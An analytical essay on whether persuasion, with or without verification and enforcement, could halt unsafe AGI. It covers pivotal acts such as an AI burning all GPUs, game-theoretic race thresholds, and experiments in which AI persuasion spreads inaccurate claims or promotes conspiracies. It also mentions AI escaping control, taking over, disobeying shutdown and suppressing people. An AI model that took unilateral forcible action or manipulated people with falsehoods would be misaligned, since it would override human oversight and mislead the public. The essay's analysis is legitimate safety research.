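# Persuasion alone versus persuasion backed by verification and enforcement in halting unsafe AGI

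## What a pivotal act is, and the claim about persuasion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Several companies are trying to build both. Many researchers fear that a superintelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they disagree about how to prevent this. Some put their hopes in persuasion. They think the people able to build a superintelligence would stop if they understood the danger, perhaps because a safe and capable AI had explained it to them. Others answer that persuading people will achieve little until someone can check who has stopped and act against those who haven't.

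The danger comes from a gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. An AI's behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules engineers write line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from the trained system how it will act in a new situation. An aligned AI reliably pursues what its overseers intend, even when nobody is checking. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the world is closer to building AGI than to aligning it, since most alignment work had only trained models to avoid saying bad things, which is different from not having bad goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Building superintelligence takes a great deal of compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Developers measure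 a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

The entry *acute risk period* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines the term as the period of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilization. During this period, one careless builder could do so. It ends when humanity is mature enough, and spread widely enough, that no single act could destroy everyone.

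Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about AI risk, argued in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) that a single aligned AI would not end the danger, because its being safe does not keep someone else from building a dangerous one. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the same problem, supposes that the first AGIs will obey their owners' orders. It argues that as such systems multiply, some will belong to vicious people, who may order an attack while better people are still hoping for peace. One commenter on Barten's post disagreed, arguing that an aligned AI with a head start could build up so much industry that no later rival would ever catch up, and defence would then hold without any ban. Barten replied that most people would find such an expansion frightening, and that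 an AI truly aligned with them would have to respect that. If the commenter is right, persuading other builders hardly matters. Barten is betting that attack will beat defence, in which case something has to stop the other builders.

### A deliberately narrow term

In alignment research, a pivotal act is an action that would decisively improve humanity's chances. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Pivotal act*, the standard reference for the term, defines such acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), dates the entry to 2015 and reports that the term spread quickly after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought most people had picked it up from context and never read the definition. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well, but since late 2021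 researchers have used it only for events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

Arbital calls the definition "guarded" because people whose project turns out to matter less than they had thought are tempted to argue that it matters indirectly. Suppose an applicant for an AI safety grant wants to write a paper about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper would be only one of many small influences on how friendly nations are to each other, which is Arbital's own example of an outcome with many contributing causes. A persuasion campaign that leaves officials somewhat more worried about AI looks much like another small influence of this kind.

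Arbital describes an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each would have about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but the situation would be fundamentally different. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a pivotal act, because either would leave the alignment problem unsolved.

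The entry explains the idea mainly through a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are those that turn out well, and black aces are those that do not. Dealing continues until an ace ends the game. A card that makes the deal 1% slower is not pivotal. Neither is a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though it is highly desirable. A card that shifts the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from being drawn also transforms the game, although Arbital adds that this would not necessarily be good.

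If nine aces in ten are black, the first ace has a 90% chance of being black whether it turns up in five years or in fifty, so the speed of the draw doesn't affect the odds. Raemon complained that people had begun to call any delay of a few years or decades pivotal. A commenter sensibly suggested that a delay should count if somebody has a plan for the extra time. For example, if a second project would secure the future provided that humanity survives six years after the first AGI, then a delay of six years is enough.

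Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act, taken alone, fails the same test. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and did the most to shape the concept, imagined an aligned AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He offered this as a toy example, not a plan. Destroying the chips would only cause a delay, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run on whatever hardware was left. Barten noted that the AI might have to go on melting new hardware indefinitely. His later post, *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* (2025), argues that people who did not understand why they could not have GPUs would rebel, so the AI would have to suppress them permanently. On this view, the act consists mainly of keeping people from doing something they want to do, and the hardware is incidental.

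Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case. The entry gives no reason, but one possible reason is that such a government would prevent unsafe AGI only while it lasted and its monitors missed nobody, and neither is certain. Arbital does count preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising as a potential pivotal act, even if the prevention is temporary, so the regime's status depends on whether it actually prevents them. This sets a high bar for persuasion, which would be pivotal if every possible builder were convinced and stayed convinced. If it convinced most of them for some years, it would slow the development of unsafe AGI but not stop it.

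### One act or many

Talk of burning other people's property alarmed readers who shared the underlying worry. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed keeping the aim of a decisive change but reaching it through many people and institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place.

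Critch gave two main reasons for preferring the process. It is safer because the world can change piece by piece rather than all at once. It is also easier because nobody has to alarm others by planning to transform the world alone. A laboratory known to be planning to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten those rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to recruit staff willing to break property law and cross borders, and its chief executive might wonder when those employees would turn on the company. Critch did not predict that a distributed process would succeed, and conceded that coordinating many actors is usually harder than acting alone.

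Yudkowsky replied under the post that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused monitoring. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. His objection shows that Critch's example, once the details are filled in, involves surveillance of everyone and force against those who refuse, though it doesn't show that a process must fail. Spreading the work over many institutions changes who does the surveillance and enforcement, and with what legitimacy, but doesn't remove the need for either.

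A longer reply in the same discussion welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to ruling out single acts in advance. It argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, a community that has made the subject shameful will be unprepared in the cases where it matters. The reply also noted that "safer" can mean less likely to cause harm or more likely to prevent it. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did far more harm. A cautious AI project could likewise avoid causing a disaster and still fail to prevent one. The reply added that each additional step or participant in a plan creates another point where the plan can fail or a flaw can go unnoticed.

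The underlying disagreement is about how dangerous systems become safe. A critic of the concept, commenting on Raemon's post, compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where safety comes from many modest measures and layers of defence and very little from heroic rescues. The opposing view in that exchange was that AGI destroys the world by default and is too new for such general lessons to count for much. Raemon's position seems the most useful here. Anyone who dislikes the concept can do without it, but the question remains whether a set of plans, taken together, gets humanity out of the acute risk period. Many plans that sound helpful do not, even when combined. That question applies to a process of persuasion as much as to a single act.

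### Three claims about persuasion

People who expect persuasion to help with unsafe AGI, and people who doubt it, are often arguing about different claims. Three need to be kept apart:

- Persuasion can suffice. Once the right people believe in the danger, they will refrain without anyone checking or compelling them.
- Persuasion is a necessary first step. Nobody will build the institutions that halt unsafe AGI until enough people want them.
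- Persuasion adds little without institutions. Until monitoring and penalties exist, changed minds alter the odds only slightly.

Tegmark comes closest to holding that persuasion can suffice. *The Hopium Wars* describes the competition between the United States and China as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Leaders who understood this would stop their own companies out of national self-interest, without a treaty (whether the payoffs work that way is a separate question). But Tegmark's plan relies on persuasion only between the two countries, and on regulation within them. Each would adopt binding safety standards and require developers to give quantitative guarantees before an AGI is approved, much as drug makers must measure side effects. The United States and China would then strong-arm all other countries into doing the same.

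An aligned AI might supply the belief. In the strongest version of this idea, the AI argues so well and so honestly that the world voluntarily halts unsafe AGI. Barten's 2025 post describes a more modest version, a "gentle foom" ("foom" is forum slang for an AI that improves itself explosively). The AI would demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, explain the danger and the remedy, and then switch itself off, leaving humanity to choose. Barten calls this a pivotal act, but by Arbital's standard it becomes one only if humanity then chooses well and keeps to its choice. The choice Barten has in mind is to regulate AI and hardware, so the proposal belongs with the claim that persuasion comes first.

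According to *open letter to doomers*, the campaign group ControlAI first works out how to stop dangerous AI and then persuades the people who together could do it, mostly legislators. It had already spoken with more than 100 politicians in Britain. There is less agreement on what such people need to hear. The commenter who put faith in defence also thought that doubt about misalignment was the biggest obstacle to a ban. If so, research demonstrating the risk would be the best available way to win one. Barten, however, had found in public debate that people readily believe an AI might be misaligned but doubt that it could become powerful enough to take over.

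In a passage that Critch quotes, Yudkowsky argues bluntly that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything would be "cool" but would not keep a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Barten's 2023 post similarly concludes that, without a pivotal act, safety depends on regulation that can deny anyone access to advanced AI for as long as necessary. On this view, persuasion may still have to come first, because regulation needs supporters, but it cannot be enough by itself.

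MIRI (2024) proposes that governments build an "off-switch" before they have decided to use it. They would identify the relevant parties, track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites, and settle who gives which orders in a shutdown. They could decide to shut development down later, or never. This plan still requires persuasion, but the first round can be easier because an off-switch would also help with smaller AI accidents, so people who reject a full ban might support it.

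Whatever the order, persuasion halts a project only if several conditions hold. Decision-makers have to believe in the danger and keep believing in it when restraint means giving up more. They have to turn that belief into a rule that binds them and their successors. Monitors have to be able to tell whether builders are following the rule, using evidence that a distrustful rival will accept. Violators have to expect a penalty before they can finish the forbidden system. The arrangement also has to cover everyone able to build such a system, including people whom no argument has persuaded.

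## When shared belief is enough to stop a race

Suppose persuasion has convinced the leaders of two rival states that superintelligence could kill everyone. Each state can pause its most advanced AI work or advance it, and neither can be certain what the other is doing. Whether they stop depends on what each expects to get if both pause, if both advance, if it advances alone, and if it pauses while the rival advances. Persuasion works by changing those expectations, so whether it is enough depends on how far they have to change before both states pause.

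### Two games

People who think the race cannot be stopped usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple version with nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, there is a standoff and each loses the 1 it spent. Building is better against a rival that refrains (1 instead of 0) and against a rival that builds (−1 instead of −2), so both build and end up with −1 instead of 0.

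The assurance game is better known as the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only their own choice. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt rabbits. Both hunters prefer the stag, but each does better to go after a rabbit if they expect the other to leave. An article in Fortune (2026) applies the stag hunt to the United States and China.

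Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by the philosophy teacher, thought in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence would be very unstable because the incentive to break out would be too great. Hunter Ash, quoted in the same post, adds that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. In Ash's view, a state that waited could not retaliate, so deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue instead that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war or destroy the state that loses control of it, so both states should prefer that nobody builds it.

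Both sides can be right, because the same race can be either game, depending on what the states believe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still accelerate. The model assumes that one country is certain to build AGI, so restraint can only mean going more slowly.

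### The payoffs, term by term

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the choice in a way that lets beliefs vary. Each state places a value Y on surviving, whoever is in charge, and a further value Z on strategic control. If neither state gets ahead unopposed, each holds a share χ of that control. Developing AI costs c, and pausing costs a smaller amount, d. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is p₀ if both states pause, p₁ if one advances and p₂ if both do.

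In Gan's illustrative example, survival is worth 1 and control is worth 4, with equal shares of control. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both sides pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.

| What happens | Payoff to the state | With Gan's values | If any advance carries risk p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 | 2.5 |
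| It advances alone (breakout) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 | 4.2 − 5p |
| Both advance (race) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 | 2.2 − 3p |
| It waits while the rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 | 0.8 − p |

When both states pause, for example, each has survival, worth 1, and half of the control, worth 2. Each has a 90% chance of keeping both, which gives an expected value of 2.5 after subtracting a loss of 0.2. A state that breaks out successfully gets all the control, and one that waits gets none. These values make the game a prisoner's dilemma, since breaking out beats pausing together (3.2 against 2.5) and racing beats waiting (1.0 against 0.6). Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The numbers illustrate how the parts of the model combine and are not estimates for any real country.

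### How strong the belief has to be

The table's last column is a calculation from Gan's formulas, not a result in the paper. It assumes both states believe the probability of catastrophe is p whether one or both of them advance. The risk if both pause stays at 10%.

Breaking out is then better than pausing together only while 4.2 − 5p is more than 2.5, which means while p is below 0.34. Racing is better than waiting only while 2.2 − 3p is more than 0.8 − p, which means while p is below 0.70. These are the payoffs at three levels of belief:

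| Believed risk | Both pause | Breakout | Race | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Advance, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do what the rival does |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When leaders put the chance of catastrophe below 34%, each state wants the other to pause but would cheat if it did. This can be true even of leaders who sincerely worry about a 20% chance, so an agreement between them needs deterrence, a consequence severe and likely enough to make cheating not worthwhile. Between 34% and 70%, the game is a stag hunt. Neither state wants to cheat on a rival that is pausing, but each will race if it expects the other to, so both need assurance that the other will pause. Above 70%, each state pauses even if its rival does not, so they need neither a treaty nor inspectors. Tegmark's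 hope for restraint without a treaty is most likely to hold in this range.

In the middle range, the assurance a state needs about its rival falls quickly as its own belief in the risk grows. By the same calculation, a state that puts the risk at 40% should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to pause too. At a believed risk of 50% it needs only 33% confidence, and at 60% only 13%. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the confidence needed falls as the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and waiting alone 0, so a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

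Katzke and Futerman also distinguish verification from commitment. A commitment device changes the payoffs, for example by making a leader lose face for breaking a public promise. They doubt that any realistic device could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Verification shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. In a stag hunt that can be enough, because a state that sees its rival pausing already wants to pause.

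According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have said only that it is not zero. A government that believed the risk was 10% would be far below the 34% threshold. The post gives more reason for hope because its threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. In Gan's example the stakes are much closer together, since extinction leaves a state with nothing and sole control leaves it with 5. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to how a president would weigh the two outcomes.

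### The prize matters too

The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions behind them change. Each row below changes one assumption in the worked example.

| Assumption | Cheating stops paying at | Pausing is best regardless from |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 34% | 70% |
| Control is worth 2 instead of 4 | 20% | 40% |
| Control is worth 8 instead of 4 | 43% | 85% |
| Developing costs no more than pausing | 46% | 100% |
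| Each programme adds its own independent risk | 34% | 36% |

The 70% threshold is the more fragile of the two. If one reckless programme is as dangerous as two, a state that joins the race adds no danger and might win half of the control. Only the extra 0.6 that development costs holds it back, and without that cost, racing beats waiting at any risk short of certainty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same result because in its main model only the first superintelligence affects the outcome. The author concedes in the comments that this changes if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. When each programme carries its own independent risk, the middle range nearly vanishes, and a state that believes the risk is 36% stays out even if its rival races. Persuading leaders that their own project would add to the danger may therefore do more to prevent a race than raising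 their estimate of the overall danger.

A warning about the risks of AI can also make winning the race seem more valuable. Aschenbrenner argued that governments alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. For example, a government that puts the risk at 30% and values control at 4 is tempted to cheat. A briefing raises its estimate of the risk to 40%, which would otherwise be enough to remove the temptation, but also convinces it that superintelligence would be twice as valuable as it had thought. The threshold for removing the temptation rises to 43%, so the government is still tempted. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's post raised a more personal version of this problem, in which a leader who takes superintelligence seriously may also hope that it will cure ageing.

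Persuasion could stop a race by convincing leaders that they would gain less from winning it. An article in Lawfare argues that military technology spreads quickly, and that a temporary lead brings a country only small rewards unless it uses that lead to disable its rival for good. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If leaders accepted this, a breakout would be worth less to them and a modest fear of catastrophe might be enough to stop them. However, Karl Mueller notes in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether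 or not they are right. A leader who wrongly thinks that superintelligence would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless will still want to get it first.

An article from the Lowy Institute argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, which makes it rational to ignore the risk. This is too strong, because a state shares the risk it creates, and a high enough chance of catastrophe makes racing a bad choice even if the state would win unopposed. The argument better describes a race already under way, where a state that expects to lose its sovereignty if it waits may keep racing at levels of risk that would have kept it from starting.

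### When governments disagree

Now suppose the two governments disagree about the risk, with one putting it at 50% and the other at 20%. The less worried government advances whatever its rival does. The more worried one sees this and advances too, because racing is worth 0.7 to it and waiting only 0.3. Persuading only one side has not stopped the race. If the more worried government had put the risk at 80%, it would have waited, and its rival would have built the dangerous system alone.

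One side's very strong belief that a race would be catastrophic can even make a breakout more attractive to the other. Gan considers a scenario in which racing from the start of a pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart development is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the rival.

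A leader may also think that only the rival's AI is dangerous. Suppose a government puts the risk from its own AI at 10% and trusts its engineers to keep it there. The government then values breaking out at 3.7 and pausing together at 2.5. If the rival advances and each side is equally likely to finish first, racing is better than waiting, even if the government is certain that the rival's AI would end in catastrophe. Persuading this leader that the rival's AI is reckless will not lead them to hold back, and may give them a reason to hurry.

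Katzke and Futerman describe a milder case, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it regards as equally fatal. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, even though it admits that this could end humanity. To change its mind, someone would have to convince it either that its own project is more dangerous than it thinks or that China is less likely to go ahead.

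The two sides may also have different stakes. If a pause would leave one state with 40% of strategic control and the other with 60%, the weaker state is tempted to cheat unless it believes the risk is at least 41%, while the threshold for the stronger state is 27%. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Another Lawfare article argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperating then preserves the existing balance of power. Both articles suggest that the same evidence of danger will persuade the country in front more easily than the one behind.

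### Promises and successors

Two governments may agree about the risk without knowing that they agree. Suppose both put the risk at 50%, but each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is only pretending to be worried. Each is then only 20% confident that the other will pause, less than the 33% it needs to pause itself, so both race. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues call for coordination based on common knowledge of the risks, which means that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way, so it does not explain how rivals would reach that point.

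Talking about the danger is not enough, because a government that plans to cheat also has reason to sound frightened. A state that believes the risk is 20% still does best if it advances while its rival pauses. Before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in autumn 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). This shows that the subject had reached both leaders, but not what probability of catastrophe either would act on. Companies face the same suspicion. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) recalls a private meeting at which researchers from leading laboratories said that development might have to slow. Wagman believed them, but thought it fair to ask whether a call to slow the race also served the companies leading it.

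War is wasteful, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two main reasons why they sometimes cannot. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They can also face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a bargain but at least one would later have reason to break it, and nothing can force that state to comply. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem, in particular, creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before either side finishes building it.

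The commitment problem is acute here because a state with a decisive advantage could break its promises without fear of the consequences, and its rivals know this in advance. A credible promise to share control after winning could calm them. If the loser could count on keeping a quarter of the control, the thresholds in the worked example would fall from 34% and 70% to about 18% and 40%, since a state would gain less by winning and lose less by losing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related strategy, in which the United States would demonstrate that it will not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Repeated dealings usually help with commitment problems, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. But a player can't punish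 cheating in the next round if the cheating has already decided who is in control.

Changes of leader create the same problem without any bad faith. A president who puts the risk at 50% can sincerely promise to pause, but the next president may not agree. Suppose a pause has to last five years, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone unconvinced takes over in the rival state. The chance that the rival stays convinced throughout is 59%. That is enough for a government that puts the risk at 50% and needs 33% confidence in its rival, but not for one that puts the risk at 40% and needs 67%. This calculation leaves out the chance that a convinced leader changes their mind while in office.

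The two powers can cooperate without becoming friends. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, writing about nuclear weapons in 1961, defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, and Gan adopts that definition for AI. Wagman similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need to agree only on what would be a catastrophe and on the warning signs that should make them brake. In Wagman's view, restraint is rational when each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. That describes the middle range, where each government has to be able to predict what the other will do.

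Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both powers. This requires each to prefer mutual restraint to a successful breakout. In the worked example, both must put the risk at 34% or more, unless the prize is smaller than Gan supposes. Each must also expect the other to hold back, since otherwise racing is just as rational throughout the middle range. In their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, which could give each side this confidence. But if either government puts the risk at 20%, an audit showing that its rival has paused would only assure it that a breakout would go unopposed. That government will hold back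 only if it expects its own cheating to be caught in time and answered.

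## How far AI can change minds, and for how long

In Li Gan's example, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% will cheat on a pause, while one that puts it at 50% will match a rival's restraint. Moving leaders from 20% to 50% would be a large change in belief. Researchers have tested the persuasiveness of conversational AI on tens of thousands of ordinary people, mostly on politics and conspiracy theories, but not on heads of government.

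### From conspiracy theories to champion debaters

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought met emotional needs and so resisted evidence. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, answering the reasons that person had given, while a control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. In data on 2,044 believers, which Costello and colleagues corrected in September 2026, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, so someone who began 80% sure would end up about 64% sure.

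Talking with AI can also change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the AIs moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially opposed the statement.

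Several of the same researchers then tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the issues in advance, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

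### Facts, whether or not they are true

Larger models are more persuasive, but later training and prompting can matter more than size. In the 2025 experiments, ten times more training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second AI to pick the reply most likely to persuade. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI will therefore not be confined to a few well-funded laboratories.

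The most effective methods all put more checkable claims into a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a human debater's speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters coached to beat it disappeared. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) reached a similar conclusion by removing possible causes one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when it wrote half as much, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

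The claims also become less accurate as the AI becomes more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But people rarely notice them. In the 2026 contest with human experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

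An AI can push people away from the truth as well as towards it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. In a later experiment, they told the standard model to use only accurate claims. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. An AI with a good case for halting AGI would thus lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth, but its opponents' AIs could make false claims and be just as persuasive.

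### How quickly the effect fades

A pause has to last for years, so what remains of an effect after some months matters more than its initial size.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | About 20% less belief | Effect still present after 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political opinions | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after 1 month |
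| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, political opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| The same, human persuaders | 7.3 points | No detectable effect after 5–10 months |

If the changes in political opinion had kept fading at the first month's rate, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months. Most of the change seems to disappear quickly while a small part lasts, although the two studies used different models and issues.

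Suppose a leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% responds like the participants in the 2026 study. One conversation raises the estimate to about 43%, above the 34% at which cheating stops being worthwhile in Gan's example. Ten months later the estimate is back to about 32%, and cheating is worthwhile again. This is only an illustration, because a probability of catastrophe is not the same as agreement with a policy, but it shows why a single successful briefing is not enough. An AI adviser could repeat the case for halting every week, but an AI working for a company that wants to continue, or for a general who fears falling behind, could repeat the opposing case just as often. These experiments did not test what someone believes after years of hearing both.

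### From opinions to costly actions

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

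The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who already did. If leaders respond similarly, an AI could convince a sceptical president that AGI is dangerous but fail to get a convinced one to act. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions they measured as relatively undemanding, whereas a leader who halted a national AI programme would be giving up what may be the largest prize in history.

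In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither conversation had a detectable effect.

Participants in the experiments were also paid for their attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to a debate. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in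 *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in experiments have occurred outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks it is difficult to get people's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

### Argument, demonstration and manipulation

An AI could try to convince a leader by argument, demonstration or manipulation, and the resulting beliefs would differ in how well they held up. An argument gives the listener reasons they can inspect and reject, which is how Simon distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. A demonstration shows the listener something, such as an AI breaking into a secure network or disobeying an instruction to shut down. Manipulation produces a belief by deceiving people or getting around their judgement.

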